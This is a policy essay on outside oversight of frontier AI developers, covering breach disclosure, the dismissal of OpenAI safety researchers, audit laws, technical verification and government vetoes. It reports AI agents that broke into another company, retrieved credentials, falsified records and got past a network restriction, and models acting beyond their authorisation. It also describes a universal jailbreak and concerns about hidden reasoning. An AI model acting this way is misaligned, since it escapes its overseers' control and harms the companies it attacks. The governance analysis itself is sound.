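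OpenAI's first account may also have been wrong. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eight days later, officials repeated this in a briefing for the responsible minister. But in the statement it published at the end of the month, as reproduced by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. The minister's briefing relied on the company's first account while the agency was still checking that account against its own logs.

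The government was also reluctant to publicize the breach. The security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. A confidential incident report can help an agency fix a flaw, but the public learns of the incident only if the agency or the company chooses to disclose it.

OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at the October hearing and promised immediate notice of future breaches. He also said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor new models more closely during training. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches, which would make the promised notice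 a duty. Australia would still need some access to OpenAI's records to know whether the company was reporting everything it found.

### Staff warnings and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can warn of a problem before it causes an incident. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to an October 29 letter to Altman from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to Constantin's account of the letter, which cites the *New York Times* for this. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of the legislators in August.

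The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The lawsuit doesn't prove the allegations, but if the employees' warnings were as the letter describes, an outsider who had heard them in the spring could have asked to see how OpenAI was monitoring its tests.

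Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the breach, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. On September 1 the news site The Information had published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI had begun investigating the leak within weeks.

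Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* story. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the breach. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

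OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had all violated its policies on sensitive information. On October 9, its research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

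The three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. They also describe different explanations from OpenAI:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
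- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says that OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself.

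OpenAI has not disclosed specific reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link them to METR or the breach when asked. The public record therefore does not establish what information the three supposedly mishandled, whether any of it reached an outsider or whether their safety concerns influenced the decision. It also does not show who gave The Information its story, though Greenblatt denies that he did. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets or violating the employees' privacy, but a company that had punished critics would also have reason to keep its explanation vague.

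The dismissals could weaken outside monitoring even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Whichever side is right, such rules would help companies protect their secrets and let employees know what they may say. Whistleblower law can protect people who report a danger, but much of an auditor's work depends on ordinary conversations that happen before anyone has identified one.

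### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires yearly bias audits of some software that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice employers themselves decide whether theirs does.

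In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how well this worked by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have concluded that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider couldn't tell these cases from violations. The paper's term for this is "null compliance". An employer whose audit revealed bias would also have had a reason to decide that the law did not apply and to publish nothing.

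In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

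Complaints were a poor way to detect violations here, since a rejected applicant seldom knows that software ranked her, let alone whether anyone audited it. The 17 cases were only potential violations, but the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department's own checks were also weak. Frontier developers should be easier to monitor because there are few of them, and an overseer could list the companies a rule covers. The overseer would still have to avoid letting each company decide which of its models or internal uses the rule covers.

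### Technical checks on a company's claims

Some monitoring could rely less on trusting the developer. A developer might show an auditor a safe model but give customers a different one. To prevent this, the developer could first publish a fingerprint of the audited model, a short code computed from its weights that would change if the weights did. The developer could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model with that fingerprint produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights.

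Such proofs exist but are slow. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reports generating one in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model of that size normally answers in seconds, and frontier models are probably much larger. An auditor might use proofs to check a few answers chosen at random, but a company could not attach one to every reply. Hardware attestation, in which a secure chip signs a statement of which program it ran, is faster, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and make sure that nobody has tampered with the chip. Neither method can show that the model it identifies is safe.

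An auditor could check a developer's claims about a training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save checkpoints during the run and record which data it used between them. The auditor would then pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the first and see whether the result matched the second. This takes a lot of computing power, and small differences between chips can prevent an exact match. It also can't reveal a training run that the developer left out of its records.

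An auditor could look for hidden runs using compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. Its declared training, research and customer services account for 2.5 million, and repairs and idle time for 200,000. The remaining 300,000 chip-days could run 10,000 chips all month on something undeclared. The gap might be a bookkeeping error, but the auditor would know to investigate it. The method fails if the company hides chips, rents them elsewhere or labels a training run as customer service.

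| Technique | What it could show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Which model produced it | Works in research; too slow for routine use on large models |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a chip ran | Secure enclaves tried with Anthropic on small systems; not ready for checks across a whole company |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the training record is accurate | Research method; costly for frontier models |
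| Compute accounting | Whether large training runs are missing from the records | Technically difficult; auditors usually have to take the company's figures on trust |

The two highest assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose rely on compute accounting and hardware attestation, while the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 depend on people reading records, running tests and talking to staff. Even for their most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues would add rewards for employees who report undeclared computing power, since an employee may know about chips that are missing from every log.

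## Whether an outside finding can change a company's decision

After an overseer discovers a danger or a broken promise, someone still has to act on it. The overseer's power to make that happen can range from giving advice to imposing a fine.

| Degree of influence | What the overseer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Give advice that the company may ignore | A tester tells the head of safety that a safeguard fails |
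| Publishing | Tell others what it found | The tester posts the result before the launch |
| Setting conditions | Let the company go ahead only after certain steps | The company may launch once the tester has confirmed the repair |
| Vetoing | Stop the company from going ahead | The model stays off the market |
| Punishing | Impose a cost afterwards | The company pays a fine for launching with a faulty safeguard |

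### Influence and coincidence

An outside finding influences a company's decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. If a developer decided on Monday to delay a launch, a tester who recommends a delay on Tuesday did not cause it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, so influence has to be inferred. The evidence for it is stronger if the company had previously refused to make the change, or if the change repairs exactly the fault that the overseer reported. The evidence is weaker if the company's own staff had already found the problem.

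Outside testing can also influence a company in ways that outsiders can't see. A company that expects testers may fix an embarrassing fault before they arrive, and an outsider would then see only a good test result.

### Civilian review boards for police

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) has considerable power to investigate the police, but its influence over discipline is mostly advisory. It looks into complaints that officers used excessive force, abused their authority or spoke offensively, according to World Journal's *警察監督委員會撤換4委員 工會反彈*. It has its own investigators, can request body camera footage and can prosecute some cases at trials inside the police department. The police commissioner still makes the final decision on discipline, according to the City of New York's account of the board's work.

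Commissioners have used that discretion very differently. James O'Neill, who left in 2019, upheld about 80 percent of the board's recommendations, according to figures discussed at a hearing and reported in citymeetings.nyc's *Examining the fluctuation in Police Commissioner agreement with CCRB recommendations* (2025). World Journal puts the rate at 30 percent in 2024 and 91.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The commissioner had the final say throughout, so these swings probably reflect who was commissioner more than how well the board investigated.

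Deadlines may also have contributed. According to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD disciplinary process reforms and CCRB case handling* (2025), a police official told the City Council that the department had closed some of the board's cases in 2024 because the legal deadline was too close. After a policy change in March 2025, it had done so only three times by late May.

Even a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the board changes many decisions. The board bases its recommendations on the department's own penalty guide, so some agreement is to be expected. The rate also leaves out complaints that never lead to a recommendation. In fiscal 2026 the board closed 5,459 complaints and had fully investigated 34 percent of them. One witness at the 2025 hearing, Abdul Nasser Rad, put the long-term rate of discipline below 2 percent, regardless of how often the commissioner agreed in a given year.

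The commissioner can still reject the board's view entirely. In October 2023 a cyclist stood in the way of a police sergeant who wanted to park his own car on a Brooklyn sidewalk, which department policy forbids. Two officers pushed the cyclist aside, and the sergeant said he should have run the cyclist over. The board recommended discipline. Commissioner Jessica Tisch's office replied that discipline would not be "in the interest of justice", in a letter quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Commissioner Tisch Declined To Punish Cops Who Used Force* (2026).

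The department can also affect a case before it reaches the commissioner. In early fiscal 2026, police took 14 days on average to answer the board's requests for body-camera footage, up from six a year earlier. The board waited about a decade to prosecute an officer over a fatal shooting in 2016, partly because of a dispute about its authority over off-duty officers. Tisch eventually settled that dispute in the board's favour, according to CBS News' *NYPD officer faces disciplinary trial in 2016 fatal shooting of Delrawn Small*. The department let another officer retire while he awaited a disciplinary trial over a shooting, which it attributed to human error, according to Police1's *N.Y. mayor orders NYPD to review use of force policy*.

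An official may also accept a finding and do little about it. In Minneapolis, a review of police chiefs' decisions from January 2024 to May 2026 covered 84 allegations in which misconduct had occurred. Coaching was the most common response, making up about 45 percent of outcomes. FOX 9's *Minneapolis police coaching is common response to misconduct allegations, report shows* notes that coaching does not count as discipline, so the public can't see which officers received it.

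Advice still has some effect. From 2015 to 2025, the New York police carried out, partly carried out or accepted in principle 67.5 percent of the recommendations from the city's Department of Investigation. Other city agencies did so for about 85 percent, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's agreement rate with DOI recommendations compared to other agencies* (2025). But an adviser can lose influence when a new person takes over the decision, as the Civilian Complaint Review Board did for a time.

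### Who judged GPT-5.5 fit for release

AI evaluators usually have a similar advisory role. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave CAISI and AISI a near-final version and one that refused fewer requests. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. According to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. This was a serious weakness because the model had also completed, in one of ten attempts, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

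OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured copy. OpenAI released the model anyway. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company said the safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified.

OpenAI changed the safeguards after learning of the jailbreak, so AISI probably influenced them, although the other testers might have found the same weakness. AISI had no visible influence on the decision to launch. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision alone. It acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might be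 strong.

### Reviews that changed a risk report

Outside reviewers have had more visible influence over what companies write. After METR examined Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR also recommended that Anthropic improve how it tracks incidents, run additional tests and filter its training data.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic on one point. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims by a kind of instinct, without writing down any reasoning that would reveal them, though it considered this unlikely. Because METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, the review did not test whether the company would withdraw a model after an unfavourable opinion, which would cost it far more than rewriting an argument.

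### The pauses of 2026

Developers took more disruptive steps that summer and autumn. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

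The companies made each of these decisions themselves, and no outside body is known to have ordered any of them. But outsiders contributed to the first pause. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

It is less clear whether an outside finding influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. News of the decision came out on September 28, the same day that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than previous OpenAI models had. The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's own testing, and AISI's finding concerned a different model. But AISI may have told OpenAI about its results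 before publishing them, so the dates don't rule out some influence. The finding was published too late to affect the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which had begun on September 3.

A company that pauses voluntarily can also change its rules for pausing without any outsider's consent. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

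### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government acted on an outside finding. The company had released the model on June 9, after American and British government testers tried to break its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. The government may have asked Amazon for its opinion first, according to a Politico source cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

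Accounts of what followed differ. Officials reportedly spent almost 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, while a person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had suddenly received a 90-minute deadline. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*. Anthropic suspended the model only after a June 12 Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using it.

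Amazon supplied the finding, and the government forced the suspension. Anthropic had resisted withdrawing Fable 5, so it would almost certainly have left the model on the market without the order.

The public evidence for this drastic step looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported that they suspected a China-linked group of using the same technique, which Anthropic disputed.

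Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic also had a planned share sale to protect, which open hostility with the government could have disrupted.

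### Whether publication is enough

An overseer would not need a government order if publishing its findings had the same effect. The argument that publication has this effect rests on five premises.

1. The overseer can publish its finding with enough evidence for readers to believe it.
2. Customers, investors, courts or legislators notice.
3. At least one of these groups cares enough to act.
4. Their reaction costs the company more than changing its plan would.
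5. They react before the harm occurs, or the company changes its plan because it expects them to.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the evaluator's terms, which often let the company remove evidence. The second is usually true of well-known AI companies. OpenAI's system card reported AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also covered it.

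The third premise is weaker, because the people who buy a model may not be the ones it endangers. A criminal who uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital harms the hospital and its patients, while other customers still have a model that works well. Transformer criticised the release of GPT-5.5 and, in the same issue, described the model as apparently the best available to the public. A customer could have read both statements and still bought it. Investors also have little reason to object to a danger that does not threaten the company's income.

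Courts and legislators can impose larger consequences, as the fourth premise requires, but a court needs a law that the company may have broken, and a legislature may need years to pass one. A public body can also leave an overseer's recommendations unanswered. *Akron police oversight board has made 39 recommendations* (WVXU, 2026) reports that officials in Akron, Ohio, answered only seven of the board's recommendations within 45 days and had yet to answer almost half. The board complained that this left no public record of whether the city had accepted or rejected its advice, so residents could not tell which decision to criticise.

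New York's board offers some evidence that publicity can influence decisions. By April 2025 people were openly discussing how seldom the commissioner followed its advice, and the rate later rose sharply. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, promised stronger police accountability and replaced four of the five board members he appoints directly. Public criticism may have helped bring about these changes, but they took more than a year, and an AI developer could release several models in that time.

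Publishing a finding is therefore most likely to change a company's decision when the fault harms paying customers and the decision can still be reversed. Publication is a poor substitute for a veto when the people in danger are not customers.

### Arguments for and against an outside veto

A veto can delay access to a model. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) cites critics who thought this gave Chinese developers time to catch up. The export-control order also cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 for cyber defence. OpenAI, which had staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

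A law could limit delays by letting a launch go ahead after a fixed period unless the overseer gave reasons to stop it. The overseer would need enough staff to meet the deadline. New York's police board takes 463 days on average to complete an investigation that confirms misconduct, which would be far too slow for AI.

An overseer can also block a model that is safe. A temporary delay is worth its cost if

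q × H > D

where q is the chance that the reported danger is real, H is the harm that the delay would prevent if it is, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose a two-week delay would cost $200 million and could prevent $10 billion of harm. It is worthwhile if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the danger is real. These figures are invented, but they show why an overseer need not be certain before it asks for a short delay.

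The calculation also explains Anthropic's best objection to the Fable 5 order. If anyone could do the same thing with other models already on sale, suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm, even though Amazon's finding was accurate. An overseer should therefore test comparable models before it blocks one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

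Critics also question whether outsiders know enough to decide. The NYC PBA, a police officers' union, accuses the CCRB of hiring unqualified and biased investigators. It points out that in 2025 the board overturned only 486 of its investigators' 10,279 recommendations. The union represents the officers under investigation, and the low number could equally mean that the investigators were usually right. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is good evidence that outsiders can test an AI model competently. Deciding whether the benefits of releasing a model outweigh the risks requires other kinds of judgment, and a government could leave that decision to an accountable official who relies on the testers for facts.

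That official may then share the blame for a bad release. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. If the model later caused harm, Anthropic could point to that approval, and the department might be reluctant to admit a mistake. Legislators could at least deal with the first problem by stating that approval does not reduce a company's liability.

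A government could also misuse a veto against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but the government's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dismiss. Its letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the government used export controls, whose application to AI models raised legal questions, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from using the models.

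Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Requiring the government to give reasons and allowing a quick appeal would make political misuse harder, though a developer might still hesitate to challenge a government it depends on for contracts.

Most of these objections are weaker against a power to set conditions. With that power, AISI could have delayed GPT-5.5 until it received a correctly configured copy and tested the repaired safeguards. AISI had found the original jailbreak in six hours, so the delay might have been only a few days. OpenAI would have remained responsible for everything else about the launch.

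## What the law lets outside bodies demand, inspect and stop

By December 2026, several laws gave public authorities the right to information from frontier developers. Of the instruments in the table, only the European Union's AI Act lets an authority test a model without the developer's consent, and none requires approval before a release. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros).

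| Instrument | Date and coverage | Demand documents | Inspect models or premises | Halt a release | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Models, including source code | Yes, on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026; above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Safety plans, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
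| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027; large developers, above $500 million | Safety plans and incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; audits from January 1, 2028; above $500 million | A published summary of each audit | A private auditor checks compliance | The auditor cannot | The auditor cannot |
| California's general business and nuisance law | Already in force; all businesses | By subpoena | Through a court | Through a court | $2,500 per violation, and surrender of profits |
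| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress; above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, for an imminent catastrophe | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a halt |
| White House Accord | September 29, 2026; six companies | No | By agreement | No | No |

The penalties differ enough to change what a company would do. In the earlier example, a developer could earn $40 million by skipping a safety test. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would not deter it, even if California were certain to catch it. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of paying were above about 7 percent. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach $40 million after 40 days. Actual totals would depend on how a court or regulator counted violations and how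 close to the maximum it set the penalty.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can send a developer a request listing the information it wants, setting a deadline and warning of fines for a misleading or incomplete answer. If the answer is insufficient, or the Office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The evaluators can ask for access through the developer's usual interface or for deeper access. Article 92 does not mention entering the developer's offices.

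Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses to provide information, give access or take a required measure. On paper, these powers give the Commission access to information and influence over decisions. Its monitoring of compliance is weaker because it receives no continuous data and depends on the developer to report serious incidents.

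A voluntary code of practice describes how a developer can meet the act's safety duties. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that companies that sign the code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code has exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A company that does not sign must satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

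The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models, including outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

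OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the Office documents about the summer's breaches, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their answers on November 24, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek, 2026).

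In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would start at least five months after the Hugging Face breach, though the Office had no enforcement powers when the breach happened.

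The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say the tests therefore fall outside the Office's authority. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that stem from development as well as use, and Bloomberg's sources say the breaches could count as a failure to do so. This defence also seems weaker for OpenAI, because one of the two models involved was already public. If the lawyers are right, the strongest law in the table doesn't cover the stage at which the summer's worst incidents occurred.

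Enforcement would also cause political friction with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and withdrawing an American model from the market would be a much larger provocation than requesting documents.

Britain has no comparable statute, and the regulator that the parliamentary committee proposed in November would need legislation before it could demand anything. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggests that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A developer would find a joint demand harder to ignore than one from a single small market, but the demand would still not be enforceable.

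### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

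The Hugging Face breach reportedly fell outside the duty because of how the law defines such an incident. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to Goyal and colleagues, a model could break into another company without triggering the duty.

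One further category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer might have argued that this applied to the breach, since OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception of its own staff, and the agents did falsify some records. But the company is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. If it decides that it has not, the state receives no report with which to check that decision. New York City's law on hiring software had a similar weakness.

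New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, much less time than California allows.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028 and publish a summary. The auditor will be able to check whether staff follow the company's plan, which an official can't do just by reading it. The public will see only the summary, so it will have to rely on the audit being done well.

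California's two newer laws regulate the auditors. SB 813 sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. The register can help a willing developer find an auditor, but neither law requires developers to admit one. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

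### Protection for employees who report a danger

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting concerns when they have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let employees raise concerns anonymously and update those who do each month on what the company has done in response. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

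The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary programmer who comes across a problem may fall outside it. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. An employee who takes the same concern to METR or a journalist can't rely on this part of the law.

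The second limit matters for embedded evaluators, who rely on ordinary conversations with staff. Nothing published shows that SB 53 would have covered the disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI. If a law protected good-faith answers to an approved evaluator's questions, employees would not have to decide during an interview whether what they know amounts to a catastrophic danger.

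The EU's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who report to an authority. It also protects those who go public under certain conditions, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report. SB 53 does not offer employees this second route.

### Federal promises, investigations and bills

The White House Accord carries no penalties, but ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with outside evaluators. The accord did not specify what their assessments had to cover, so OpenAI agreed on the scope with each evaluator.

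A public promise may also expose a company to laws against deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces such a law, and one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and can act against a company that misdescribes its safeguards. It has much weaker grounds to act against a company that makes no promises or admits that its safeguards are poor.

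The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the federal government powers designed for AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the House of Representatives. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and disclose critical safety incidents. Developers with revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

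Developers in the top tier would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

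The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal allowed only on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

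These rules address several complaints about the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. That order gave no specific details of the danger. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A government might still cite other grounds, such as export control.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable. It might not have justified an emergency order, because the bill uses nearly the same thresholds for a catastrophe as SB 53. Fathom (2026), which welcomed the bill, wants the government to have powers it can use earlier, while a gap in a company's safeguards can still be fixed. This criticism is a good one, because even if a verifier found that a company's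 monitoring failed every weekend, the secretary would have no emergency power unless the failure amounted to a present or impending catastrophe.

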